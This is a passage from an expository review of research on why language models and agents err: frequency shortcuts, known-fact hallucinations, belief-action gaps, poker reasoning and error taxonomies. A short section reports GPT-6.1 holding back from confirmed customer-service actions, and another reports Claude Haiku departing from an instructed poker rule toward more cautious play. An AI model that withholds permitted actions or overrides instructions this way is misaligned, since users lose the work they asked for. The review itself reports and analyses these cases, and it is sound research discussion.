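Hu, Tong and colleagues attribute such errors to the frequency of associations in training text. In their theory, a question activates two competing paths. One leads to the correct answer y*, and the other is a shortcut to a wrong answer yₛ. The model weights each path by π, a measure of how common its associations were in training. If c is the probability that a path produces its own answer, then approximately

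P(yₛ) / P(y*) ≥ (πₛ / π*) × (cₛ / c*) ≥ 1

so the wrong answer is at least as likely as the right one. The result needs several assumptions:

- The model gives almost no weight to anything except the two paths.
- The wording of the question does not change the relative weight of the paths.
- Each path produces almost only its own answer.
- The shortcut is more common in training than the correct path, and at least as likely to produce its own answer.

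The result depends mostly on the assumption about wording. A sentence that rules out Einstein ought to shift weight towards Witten, and if no wording can do this, the answer depends on frequency alone. Hu, Tong and colleagues also give a looser version, in which the wording can multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to B. The shortcut is then guaranteed to prevail only if it is more than B² times as common, or more than 100 times if B is 10. They acknowledge that they can't observe the training data or the weights inside these models, so the theory remains one possible explanation.

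The results contradict the simplest version of the theory, which is that models pick the more famous scientist. Hu, Tong and colleagues scored fame by the length, views and external links of a scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, but in only 45–57% of the errors, depending on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort had an error rate of 17.4% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% otherwise.

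Hu, Tong and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a more specific association, such as one between a person and an award. Another possibility is that fame makes a candidate easier to rule out, because models know more about famous people. Results from questions where the model got exactly one probe right fit this explanation. In every setting, errors were more common when the model missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate than when it missed the fact about the right one. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the error rates were 46.0% and 31.8%, respectively.

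TrapQA also has 500 questions about everyday choices where a common association suggests the wrong action. A simple example from the same work is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek-chat 36.4%. These questions have no probes, so the results don't show whether the models knew the relevant facts. A probe such as "Can a car wash clean a car that isn't there?" would help test whether they did.

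### Checking a single step of reasoning

In longer reasoning, the researcher first has to find the fact that caused the failure. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, automated this search. They gave 2,500 problems from a maths dataset to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, as the judge:

1. The small model writes a solution, and the judge checks its final answer.
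2. If the answer is wrong, the judge finds the earliest sentence that sends the solution off course.
3. If that sentence contradicts the problem or an earlier step, the judge labels it a context conflict. Otherwise, it labels the sentence a factual error.
4. The judge rewrites the factual error as a standalone question and the small model answers it.

If the small model gets the standalone question wrong, Hu, Hu and colleagues call the original error a knowledge gap. If it gets the question right, they call the error a context-sensitive factual hallucination, meaning that the model has the knowledge but the surrounding reasoning caused the error. This category made up nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations.

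The exact figures for Qwen3-4B-Instruct show how much the result depends on the judge:

| Outcome | Judge: Qwen3-235B-A22B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 66.32% | 64.40% |
| Context conflict | 7.12% | 10.20% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.80% | 4.40% |
| Context-sensitive factual hallucination | 22.76% | 21.00% |
| Context-sensitive share of all errors | 67.6% | 59.0% |

Context-sensitive errors are the largest group with either judge, but the judges may still disagree about individual solutions. The experiment also covers only two models, both small by current standards at 4 billion parameters each.

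Most of the "facts" are steps in a calculation. One example in the judge's instructions is the claim that if a + b = 5 and ab = 6, then a² + b² = 11 (the correct value is 13). In another case, a model listed the right divisors of 220 but added them to get 304 instead of 284. Calling these calculation errors hallucinations of known facts makes the finding sound broader than it is.

Rewriting the step as a short question may also make it easier, because the judge selects the relevant calculation and includes everything the small model needs. In the original solution, the small model had to select the calculation itself and copy the numbers correctly.

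A more basic problem is that the same result could occur even if context had no effect. Suppose a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, regardless of the earlier steps. About 33% of its solutions will contain at least one mistake, which is close to the real failure rate of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. If a judge finds the bad step and asks for it again as a standalone question, the model will get it right 99% of the time, because the first mistake was due to chance. To show that context caused the error, the researcher would have to restart the model several times from just before the bad step. If the model fails much more often there than on the standalone question, the context probably caused the error.

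Another experiment by Hu, Hu and colleagues gives better evidence that context matters. They had the judge add irrelevant conditions to maths problems without changing the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%. A drop this large is hard to attribute to chance, but some of it could be due to added conditions that made problems ambiguous.

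### Training a model to use what it knows

If a model gets a step right in most attempts, those attempts can help expose a mistake in another. Hu, Hu and colleagues based a training method, SSC-GRPO, on this idea. In the standard method, GRPO, a model attempts each problem several times and learns to favour attempts that score above the average for that problem. SSC-GRPO also has the model check each step against its other attempts. A step gains a point if another attempt supports it and loses one if another contradicts it. Attempts with correct final answers count four times as much as the rest. Training then gives more credit to steps with higher scores.

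After this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, and context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all answers. Knowledge gaps and context conflicts barely changed. This is the pattern one would hope for, but these figures compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so ordinary GRPO might have produced much of the same improvement. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score across seven maths and hallucination benchmarks from 57.8 to 64.3, and SSC-GRPO raised it to 66.0, so most of the gain came from the standard method.

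### Every step right, the whole problem wrong

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a program instead of a model as the main judge. A strong model divided each of 354 maths problems into intermediate steps, and the program checked all the answers by algebra. The models under test attempted each step separately. They also attempted the full problem without help, with an outline of the steps, and with both the outline and the steps' answers.

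Each model solved every step separately but never the full problem, even with all the intermediate answers, on 33–48% of the problems. After the researchers removed cases that a model had flagged as grading errors, the range was 24–37%. These shares don't apply to maths problems in general, because the researchers chose problems on which one model could solve the steps but not the full problem.

The test for a single step was also lenient, since a model needed only one correct attempt in eight to pass. A model that gets a step right only 20% of the time would pass 83% of the time. But it would get three such steps right in the same solution less than 1% of the time, so failing the full problem wouldn't show that it had trouble combining steps.

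A closer check left fewer clear cases. Wang and colleagues took 18 problems they had judged to be genuine failures to combine steps and gave them to another small model, Qwen3-8B, along with all the intermediate answers. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts, and five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. On one problem, Qwen3-8B clearly did fail to combine the steps. It solved each of the two steps alone in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight, even when given both intermediate answers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

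### Does one correct answer show knowledge?

A model may answer a question correctly once, then fail when it is worded slightly differently. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tested for this with 390 questions about the order of historical events. They counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered every rewording of it and the direct question that the larger problem required. The rewordings alone removed 15–44% of the cases that the direct questions would have accepted.

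Under the stricter test, some models still failed questions whose facts they knew. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B made no errors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 12% and DeepHermes-3 on 47%, although all three knew the individual facts about equally well. Each model had only 17 to 25 qualifying questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B solved 23 of 32 longer questions that it had previously failed, which suggests that it mostly needed room to work through the dates.

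A model may have stored a fact even if it answers an isolated question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text that leads up to the fact on Wikipedia and had it supply the missing detail. They then asked about the fact without this text, using two wordings in each of two directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

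Leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly. Many apparent knowledge gaps may therefore be failures of recall, so a researcher should repeat a failed probe with reasoning on before concluding that the model needs the fact in its prompt.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked inside the models for a difference between the two kinds of error. They sorted wrong answers by whether the model consistently answered the question correctly when asked directly, then adjusted its internal activations to push it towards true answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on known facts but less than 8% of those on unknown facts. The result supports the distinction between missing and unused knowledge, at least for the three small models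 they tested, though most errors on known facts remained.

Studies set very different standards for knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if any equivalent wording or setting produces a correct answer, while Calderon and colleagues require success on all their questions. To see how much this matters, imagine a fact that a model gets right 60% of the time, with each attempt and wording independent:

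| Study | Requirement for "known" | Chance that this fact qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | At least one of eight attempts is right | 99.9% |
| Hu, Tong and colleagues | One answer is right | 60% |
| Calderon and colleagues | More than half of eight answers are right, for each of four questions | 12% |
| Yu and colleagues | The answers to four rewordings and one direct question are all right | 8% |

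Under a more lenient standard for deciding that a model knows a fact, more of its errors count as failures to use knowledge and fewer as missing knowledge. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they use different standards.

Reporting how often the model succeeds avoids having to choose a single cut-off. For each error under study, the researcher can ask for the fact alone ten times, in at least two wordings, and repeat the main question ten times. For the microwave error, typical results might look like this:

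| Names the sink when asked alone | Goes to the sink in the task | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | A stable known-fact error |
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | An occasional slip |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Unreliable knowledge |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | A knowledge gap, or a failure of recall that reasoning might fix |

The original wrong action should not count as one of the ten repeats. The researcher picked this case because the model had failed, so including that failure would make an occasional slip look more like a stable error.

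## Telling a misread situation from a wrong decision

A model can correctly answer that the sink cleans mugs and still give the wrong answer about whether the mug it is holding is clean. When the agent in the running example carries a dirty mug to the coffee machine, its answer to "Is the mug clean?" helps show whether it misread its record or made a bad decision.

Li and colleagues compared models' factual answers with their chosen actions in 19,663 decision states. Almost half of these states come from ALFWorld, and most of the rest come from two other text games and customer service.

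They tested 17 fast systems that pick from a list of options in a single step and write no text. Fourteen of them, including JEV, are built or adapted for this, and the other three are ordinary language models with reasoning switched off. When such a system chooses badly, there is no written reasoning to examine, so factual questions are one of the few ways to find out why. For comparison, they also tested GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers and cost about 73 times as much per state as JEV.

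### Four possible outcomes

In each state, the model either gets all the factual questions right or misses at least one, and its action is either right or wrong. The table shows how often each combination occurred for JEV and what it would look like in the mug task.

| Factual answers | Action | JEV's states | With the mug | What this doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 66.0% | It answers "dirty" and goes to the sink | That the model understood everything relevant |
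| All right | Wrong | 17.3% | It answers "dirty" and goes to the coffee machine | That the only failure was in deciding |
| At least one wrong | Right | 10.4% | It answers "clean" and goes to the sink | That the wrong fact mattered, or that the model used a shortcut |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 6.4% | It answers "clean" and goes to the coffee machine | That the wrong fact caused the wrong action |

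Unless the probes cover every fact the decision depends on, a model that answers them correctly but acts wrongly may have misread a fact they left out. The model may also have overlooked the dirt until a question drew its attention to it, in which case the test would count a misreading as a wrong decision.

A model can also answer a factual question wrongly and still choose the right action. For example, if it gets the agent's location right but is wrong about which parts of the task are done, it may still correctly infer that a dirty mug has to go to the sink. On 300 coding states, JEV always chose the right action but answered only 85.2% of the factual questions correctly, so checking only its actions would have missed these errors.

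### How much does misreading contribute?

For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in states where the model had answered every factual question correctly. JEV is at the bottom of that range, at 73%. It chose wrongly in 23.7% of all states, including 17.3% where it had answered every factual question correctly.

JEV chose wrongly more often when it got a fact about the state wrong (about 38%, or 6.4 out of 16.8) than when it read the state correctly (about 21%, or 17.3 out of 83.3). Most of its errors still came in states it read correctly, because it read about five times as many states correctly as it misread.

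JEV read the state correctly in 73% of the cases where it made an error, compared with 83% of all states. If its errors had nothing to do with its reading, the two figures would be about the same, so errors are more common than expected where JEV got a fact wrong. The same is true of the other systems in the table.

| System | States read correctly | Share of errors that follow correct reading | Error rate after correct reading | Error rate after a wrong fact | Errors removed if the two rates were equal |
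|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 10.5% | 29.9% | 10% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 80.9% | 17.2% | 32.2% | 9% |
| JEV | 83.3% | 73.1% | 20.8% | 38.1% | 12% |
| Kev-9B | 60.0% | 49.2% | 30.7% | 47.5% | 18% |

The last column is not a result from Li and colleagues, but a calculation from their figures. It estimates how many errors would disappear if a model did as well in the states it misread as it does in the others. For JEV, this is

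0.167 × (0.381 − 0.208) / 0.237 = 0.12

where 0.167 is the share of states with a wrong fact and 0.237 is the overall error rate. Even if every misreading counted as a hallucination, eliminating them would therefore leave about 88% of JEV's errors.

This estimate assumes that the misread states are otherwise no harder than the rest, which is unlikely. A long, confusing record makes it harder both to report the facts and to choose an action, so misreading probably doesn't explain all of the gap between 21% and 38%. The estimate could also be too low, because the questions may have missed some misreadings and the wrong location labels in ALFWorld put some correctly read states in the wrong group. The true figure could be well above or below 12%.

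The share of errors that follow correct reading also rises as models get better at reading, for the same reason that the share of known-fact errors in TrapQA rose with knowledge. If JEV read 94.3% of states correctly, as GPT-6.1 does, but its error rates after correct reading and after misreading stayed the same, it would make slightly fewer errors overall (21.8% instead of 23.7%). The share that follow correct reading would rise from 73% to 90%, so JEV would look more prone to bad decisions even though it was no worse at deciding from the facts. Likewise, GPT-6.1's 85% doesn't show that it decides badly, since its error rate after correct reading is half of JEV's.

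### Costly errors and shared errors

Counting every error equally understates the harm associated with misreading. Li and colleagues replayed the wrong actions of the 14 fast systems that chose correctly in more than half of all states. In TextWorld's cooking games, 20% of errors after a wrong fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of errors after correct reading. In the gridworld BabyAI, 58% of errors after a wrong fact added at least two steps, compared with 44% of errors after correct reading. In ALFWorld, by contrast, almost every mistake was reversible, and errors after correct reading did slightly more harm.

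In the same 141 states, all 14 systems also read the situation correctly but made a wrong choice. This overlap would not have occurred if each system's errors had been spread at random among similar states. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors come from properties of particular states. That may be right, but every system would also fail together if the gold set left out a good action or the questions didn't cover an important fact. GPT-6.1 chose a listed action in 40% of these states, so a model can find an answer by reasoning in at least some of them. The others are worth checking by hand.

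Some wrong actions reflect a difference in policy. In customer-service tasks, the expected action is often to make a change that the customer has just confirmed. GPT-6.1 replied to the customer instead in 16.7% of the states that called for an action in the company's system, and in another 5.3% it looked something up again first. These two behaviors account for 80% of its customer-service errors. The answer key comes from successful recorded conversations, so this caution counts as a mistake, although some companies might prefer it.

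### When the facts settle the action

To rule out the influence of facts the probes didn't ask about, Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,200 states from their artificial world of ordered rules, where the probes cover every fact needed to choose the right action. In a version about a mug, rule 1 might be "If the mug is dirty, wash it" and rule 2 "If the coffee machine is empty, put the mug in it". If the mug is dirty and the machine is empty, both rules apply, but rule 1 comes first, so the agent must wash the mug. The states also include facts that no rule mentions, each of which suggests some other plausible action.

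The researchers prompted the model for the action under several conditions. In one, the model received the full record. In another, it received only a list of the facts. In a third, it received the record followed by its own earlier answers to the factual questions.

| System | Record only | Facts only | Record and own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
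| Vega-27B | 69.1% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 100% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |

JEV can find each relevant fact when asked for it and can apply the rules perfectly when given a list of the facts, but it has trouble doing both at once. Adding its own answers about the facts to the record removes most of this difficulty, even though they add no new information. Adding the current values of irrelevant facts in the same format lowered JEV's accuracy to 75.1%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

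The kinds of error differ between systems. When given only the record, JEV made 251 errors. In 125 of them, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one. In 103, it acted on a fact that no rule mentions, and in the other 23, it took the default action although a rule applied. Irrelevant facts distracted Clef-27B much more than JEV. Removing them raised Clef-27B's accuracy by 33 percentage points and JEV's by about 8.

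GPT-6.1 made only 86 errors, and it had all four relevant facts right in 26 of them (30%), compared with at least 97% of JEV's errors. GPT-6.1's own answers were little help because they repeated its misreadings, with 114 wrong values across the 1,200 states.

That 30% is far below the 85% of GPT-6.1's errors that followed a correct reading in the full benchmark. Some of the difference must come from the benchmark, where many of the actions marked wrong were optimal and the questions didn't cover everything. But the generated states also require no planning, so they leave out planning errors, which a model can make even after reading the state correctly.

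When the rules are explicit, a program can ask the model for the facts and apply the rules to its answers to choose the action. This raised JEV's accuracy to 99.6% and Clef's to 100%. Another option is to give JEV its own answers only when its confidence in its first choice is below 70%. JEV then reached 93.2% accuracy and needed a second request in 38% of states.

### When the next sub-goal is missing

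Supplying facts helped much less on real states. In a sample of 2,783 states, adding the correct answers to the factual questions raised JEV's accuracy from 80.6% to 84.6% and GPT-6.1's from 90.2% to 91.5%. The questions may have been the wrong ones, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with their fuller set of questions for 644 ALFWorld states. They also tested telling the model the next sub-goal, such as going to the appliance it needs, which is the sink for the agent with the dirty mug.

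The table shows each system's accuracy without help and the change in percentage points with each addition.

| System | Without help | Correct facts | Correct sub-goal | Both, correct | Both, from the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 71.6% | +5.3 | +16.3 | +21.3 | +6.4 |
| Torchcast-27B | 48.6% | +15.5 | +27.5 | +34.6 | +6.4 |
| Clef-27B | 80.6% | +0.9 | +5.9 | +5.1 | +0.3 |
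| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5% | −0.6 | +6.4 | +8.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 | 95.3% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.1 |

JEV improved three times as much when given the sub-goal as when given the facts. This fits its answers to the separate questions, which were nearly perfect on most facts but gave the right sub-goal in only 66.8% of states. Of the 183 errors it made without help, 41% came in states where it had every fact right but the sub-goal wrong. In another 37%, it answered both correctly when asked separately but still chose a wrong action. An agent like this can answer that the mug is dirty and that the next sub-goal is to go to the sink, then walk to the coffee machine.

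Telling an agent to go to the appliance comes close to telling it the answer, so the 16-point gain doesn't measure poor planning alone. JEV still chose wrongly in 7% of states even when it had both the facts and the sub-goal.

Adding facts can even make decisions worse. In some states, the agent had seen one object it needed but not another. The added facts included the places it hadn't visited, which led Gemma to search when it should have fetched the object it had seen. Gemma's accuracy in these states fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

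An experiment with customer records gives some of the clearest evidence that a model can read a situation correctly and still take the wrong action. The researchers changed one field in a record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every question about the edited records correctly, yet in 83 matched cases they switched to the newly required action only 22–57% of the time, depending on the model. Eikos-27B, another fast system, switched in 72%.

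### Matching the repair to the pattern

These results suggest different repairs for different kinds of failure.

| What the researcher sees | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The model gets facts about its record wrong | Clearer feedback, or a shorter or better-organised record |
| It chooses well from a list of facts but badly from the full record | A summary of the current facts, or a program that applies the rules |
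| It does much better when irrelevant facts are removed | A filter that leaves them out |
| It has the facts right and the next sub-goal wrong | A planning program, or a reasoning model that sets the sub-goal |
| It has both right and still acts wrongly | A program that rejects actions that don't serve the stated sub-goal |

Li and colleagues tested summaries, programs that apply rules, and removing irrelevant facts. The last repair in the table is an untested suggestion. All their experiments test single decisions on frozen records, so a repair that worked there might not raise the success rate on whole tasks.

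When testing a repair, it makes sense to supply correct information first. If that doesn't help, the model's own answers are unlikely to help either. If it does, the test should be repeated with the model's own answers, because an agent in actual use won't be given the correct information. For JEV on household tasks, the gain was 21.3 points with correct information but only 6.4 with the model's own answers.

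### Poker players that write out their reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning down, a researcher can also check whether its decision follows from what it wrote. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, did this with models playing Texas Hold'em poker. Before each action, the model had to write four lines:

- its equity, meaning its estimated chance of winning the hand
- the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying it
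- the rule for choosing an action
- its decision

The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and copied the rule correctly. Under that rule it should have raised, but it called, citing its hand's "marginal strength".

Wang compared each decision with a reference action based on simulated hands, then sorted the errors by cause.

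| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| The stated equity was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| The decision didn't follow from the stated numbers and rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| The hand was close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Both models almost always carried out the decision they had written. The action differed from the decision line in 0.7% of cases for Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. But when Wang used a simple program to guess the decision from phrases in free text, Haiku's actions appeared to differ from its decisions in 26.4% of cases, as the program often picked up an option that the model had mentioned and rejected. Asking for the decision on a separate line is therefore a more reliable way to check whether an agent acts on its reasoning.

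This is a reason to be cautious about earlier reports of a gap between reasoning and action. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how consistent each model's written reasoning was with its action, using 20 samples per model. Scores ranged from 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2. Some of the mismatches are real. In one hand, the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote that folding was best and then raised. But because the judge was reading free text, it's hard to know how many of the others are the judge's errors.

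In 99.5% of the cases where Haiku departed from the rule, it chose a more cautious action than the rule required. Random slips in comparing two numbers would have gone in both directions. Adding an instruction to the prompt to apply the rule mechanically cut these departures by about half, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

However, these may not have been mistakes. Wang's prompt supplied the rule, so the model was repeating an instruction rather than stating its own view of good play. The rule is also crude, because it ignores position and the opponents' likely responses. Haiku may have been playing weak hands in a way it judged better than the rule. If so, it failed to follow instructions, but its reasoning may have been sound.

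### Information that a model has but doesn't report

A model may answer a probe wrongly without having misread the situation, because the right information may be present inside the model but not reach its answer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested for this in three types of game with hidden information. They asked three open models about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and trained simple classifiers to predict the same facts from the models' internal activations.

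The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five kinds of hidden fact. The exception was a secret word in a guessing game, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the activations.

A classifier can do well by computing the answer itself from raw information in the activations. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the game record alone. It did no better than chance at identifying an opponent's type or the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating). The classifiers beat chance on both, so the models had apparently computed part of the answer. The game-record predictor came close to the classifier on an opponent's habits, such as how often it plays action A, probably because those are easy to estimate by counting past moves.

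The researchers also found a gap between what the models had worked out and what they did. In simple two-action games, the best reply to the opponent's habits, as decoded from the model's activations, would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure may overstate the problem because it counts even tiny gains. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, which is a better measure of the gap's size. The models' stated estimates also supported better play than the models achieved, so the finding doesn't depend on reading their activations correctly.

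One cause of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong actions was a preference for whichever action was labelled "A". When the researchers switched the order of the two actions, the model still favoured the one labelled "A", regardless of its position. Before blaming a wrong action on poor planning, a researcher should therefore swap the labels and ask again.

These games require a model to infer hidden facts, whereas it can answer "Did the last command work?" from a message in its input. The gap between the information inside the model and the answers it gives may be smaller for such questions. Still, a wrong answer to a probe shows only that the model didn't report the fact under those conditions. Reasoning may help here, as it does with failures of recall. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, estimated most of the hidden facts much more accurately.

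### Do the results apply to agents that reason in text?

The shares of each error type found in the fast systems don't carry over to reasoning models. On the generated states, nearly all of JEV's errors followed a correct reading, while most of GPT-6.1's involved a misread fact. The repairs don't carry over either, since adding a model's own answers helped JEV a great deal but barely helped GPT-6.1. Still, agents that reason in text sometimes choose the wrong action after reading the situation correctly.

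*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) studies this in a gridworld where gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the paper examines, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still tried to move in that direction.

They also measured how well the model's actions fitted its apparent beliefs before and after it reasoned. They used classifiers to estimate from its activations where it believed it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value it lost by not taking the best action according to those estimates. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the classifiers' exact matches with the model's actual position also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. This suggests that the better fit between beliefs and actions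 didn't come from more precise beliefs.

The estimated values are a weak basis for this conclusion. They predicted the model's action in only 29.2% of new cases before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two stages, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a better fit.

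Their results on timing are easier to interpret. They stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a direction. The choice typically settled about halfway through, after changing six times on average.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) also provides evidence from larger and more recent models. It had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly reports. Each week they placed an order and wrote a diagnosis of the situation.

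All four models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their results differed much more. They scored between −0.23 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores the reports and 1 is a program that draws statistically ideal conclusions from them. Two models did worse than the simple rule, although they identified problems slightly faster than the other two.

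This is weaker evidence of right beliefs and wrong decisions than it looks, because the comparison program had the exact probability that each problem would start, continue or end, whereas the models had only a general description. A model could correctly identify a congested port and still order the wrong amount because it misjudged how long the congestion would last. The error would then be a missing or mistaken belief that didn't appear in the weekly statement.

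In simulations with long-lasting problems, the importer ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified a problem. Not all of these shortages were due to bad decisions that week, because sea freight took three weeks to arrive and the problems that were easiest to notice were often the most severe. The two lowest-scoring models had the fewest shortages in such weeks, but their records suggest that they spent more on preventing shortages than the shortages would have cost.

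## Sorting errors into types and counting the hallucinations

A researcher who probes 100 failed decisions may find that the model misread a message in one, invented a cabinet in another, and had the facts right but chose badly in many others. To say what share of the failures were hallucinations, the researcher has to sort them into types, and the result depends on how they are sorted as well as on the model.

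### Building the categories

An error taxonomy is a set of error types with rules for assigning them. One way to build one is in five steps:

1. Describe each error in a sample in free words, without a list of types.
2. Group similar descriptions.
3. Write a rule for each group, including what to do when an error fits two groups.
4. Label the errors again using only the rules, preferably with people who didn't write them.
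5. Measure how often the labellers agree, and rewrite the rules where they don't.

In the mug task, step 1 might produce the descriptions "says it washed the mug at the sink but never went there" and "thinks the failed washing command worked". Both involve the false belief that the mug is clean, so they could easily be put in the same group. A rule from step 3 could separate them by classifying an error as a misreading if the model gets a message in its record wrong, and as a hallucination if nothing in the record corresponds to the claim.

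In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) built their categories this way on a large scale. They had ten models answer questions step by step from supplied passages. Two of the four question sets were multi-hop, meaning that they required connecting facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two came from logical reasoning exams. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged more than 30,000 steps that the passages didn't support and described in its own words what was wrong with each. A program then grouped similar descriptions into 138 clusters, leaving out the 14% that didn't fit any cluster. Qwen named the clusters, and the researchers merged them into eight categories.

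| Category | Type | What it might look like in the mug task |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | Evidence | It says an unopened cabinet contains a second mug |
| Contradiction | Evidence | It says the washing command worked, although the game returned "Nothing happens." |
| Confusion | Evidence | It places a bowl from cabinet 2 in cabinet 4 |
| Evidence neglect | Evidence | It places the mug on countertop 2 after picking it up |
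| Reversed reasoning | Inference | It reasons that any mug in the coffee machine must be clean, because clean mugs go there |
| Wrong argument reading | Inference | It takes the task to be cleaning the coffee machine |
| Rule violation | Inference | It ignores the word "clean" |
| Overreaching claim | Inference | It finds three cabinets empty and concludes that all six are |

The number of categories depended partly on how finely Pham and colleagues chose to divide the errors. In the first run, more than 10,000 of the descriptions fell into a single cluster called "Formal Logical Fallacy". They wanted finer distinctions, so they ran the procedure again on the logic-exam errors with a prompt about logical structure, then merged the resulting 53 clusters into the four inference categories.

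They also repeated the whole process using a different model, Gemma 4 31B, to write the descriptions and name the clusters, and arrived at the same eight categories. The match is reassuring, although people did the final merging both times and may have had the first set in mind. The counts were less stable. When the researchers sorted Gemma's descriptions into the original clusters, reversed reasoning made up 13.3% of the inference errors, compared with 25.7% for Qwen's descriptions of the same steps.

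### Choosing categories in advance

The alternative is to start from a theory, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did in *TALES*, a collection of 122 text games. They treated solving a problem as finding a path through a space of possible states, and from this derived three abilities that an agent needs: learning the rules from feedback, keeping track of the current situation, and choosing actions that lead towards the goal. Fixing the categories in advance makes studies easier to compare, but unexpected errors have to go into categories that don't suit them.

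Many projects combine the two approaches. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so for *Agent Planning Benchmark*, a test of how well models plan before they act. They read failed plans, used language models to cluster and summarize them, and then revised the categories by hand until they had six.

In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) gave more of the work to a model. The benchmark's questions are about systems in which tokens move between places, such as whether a system can get stuck. A solver can confirm that an answer is wrong, but someone still has to work out why. They used OpenAI's Codex to help propose the failure types and to sort sampled failures into them, because a person can keep only a limited number of failures in mind and may build categories around those. That concern is sensible, but a model that both proposes and applies the categories may apply a vague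 one consistently, so a second labeller should still test the rules.

### What goes into the count

Sorting only wrong answers misses many false statements. In the human-labelled part of GRACE, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. In one, the model had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team was based. It used geographical facts that weren't in the passages and happened to reach the expected answer.

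Collecting only wrong answers can also distort comparisons between tasks. Half of the task groups in PetriBench have yes-or-no answers. Reasoning no better than a guess leads to a wrong answer about half the time on these questions, but nearly always on questions with numeric answers. A sample of wrong answers will therefore contain too few of the reasoning faults from the yes-or-no tasks.

The way repeated errors are counted also affects the share of hallucinations. In the adventure game *Zork I*, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray" for 36 steps after a hint in the game that prayers might be answered. When Cui and colleagues labelled games by hand, they counted every repeated step as a separate failure. If a run contained 36 such repeats and four attempts to use invented objects, hallucinations would be 10% of the failures by that method, but 80% if the whole loop counted once. It makes sense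 to report both figures.

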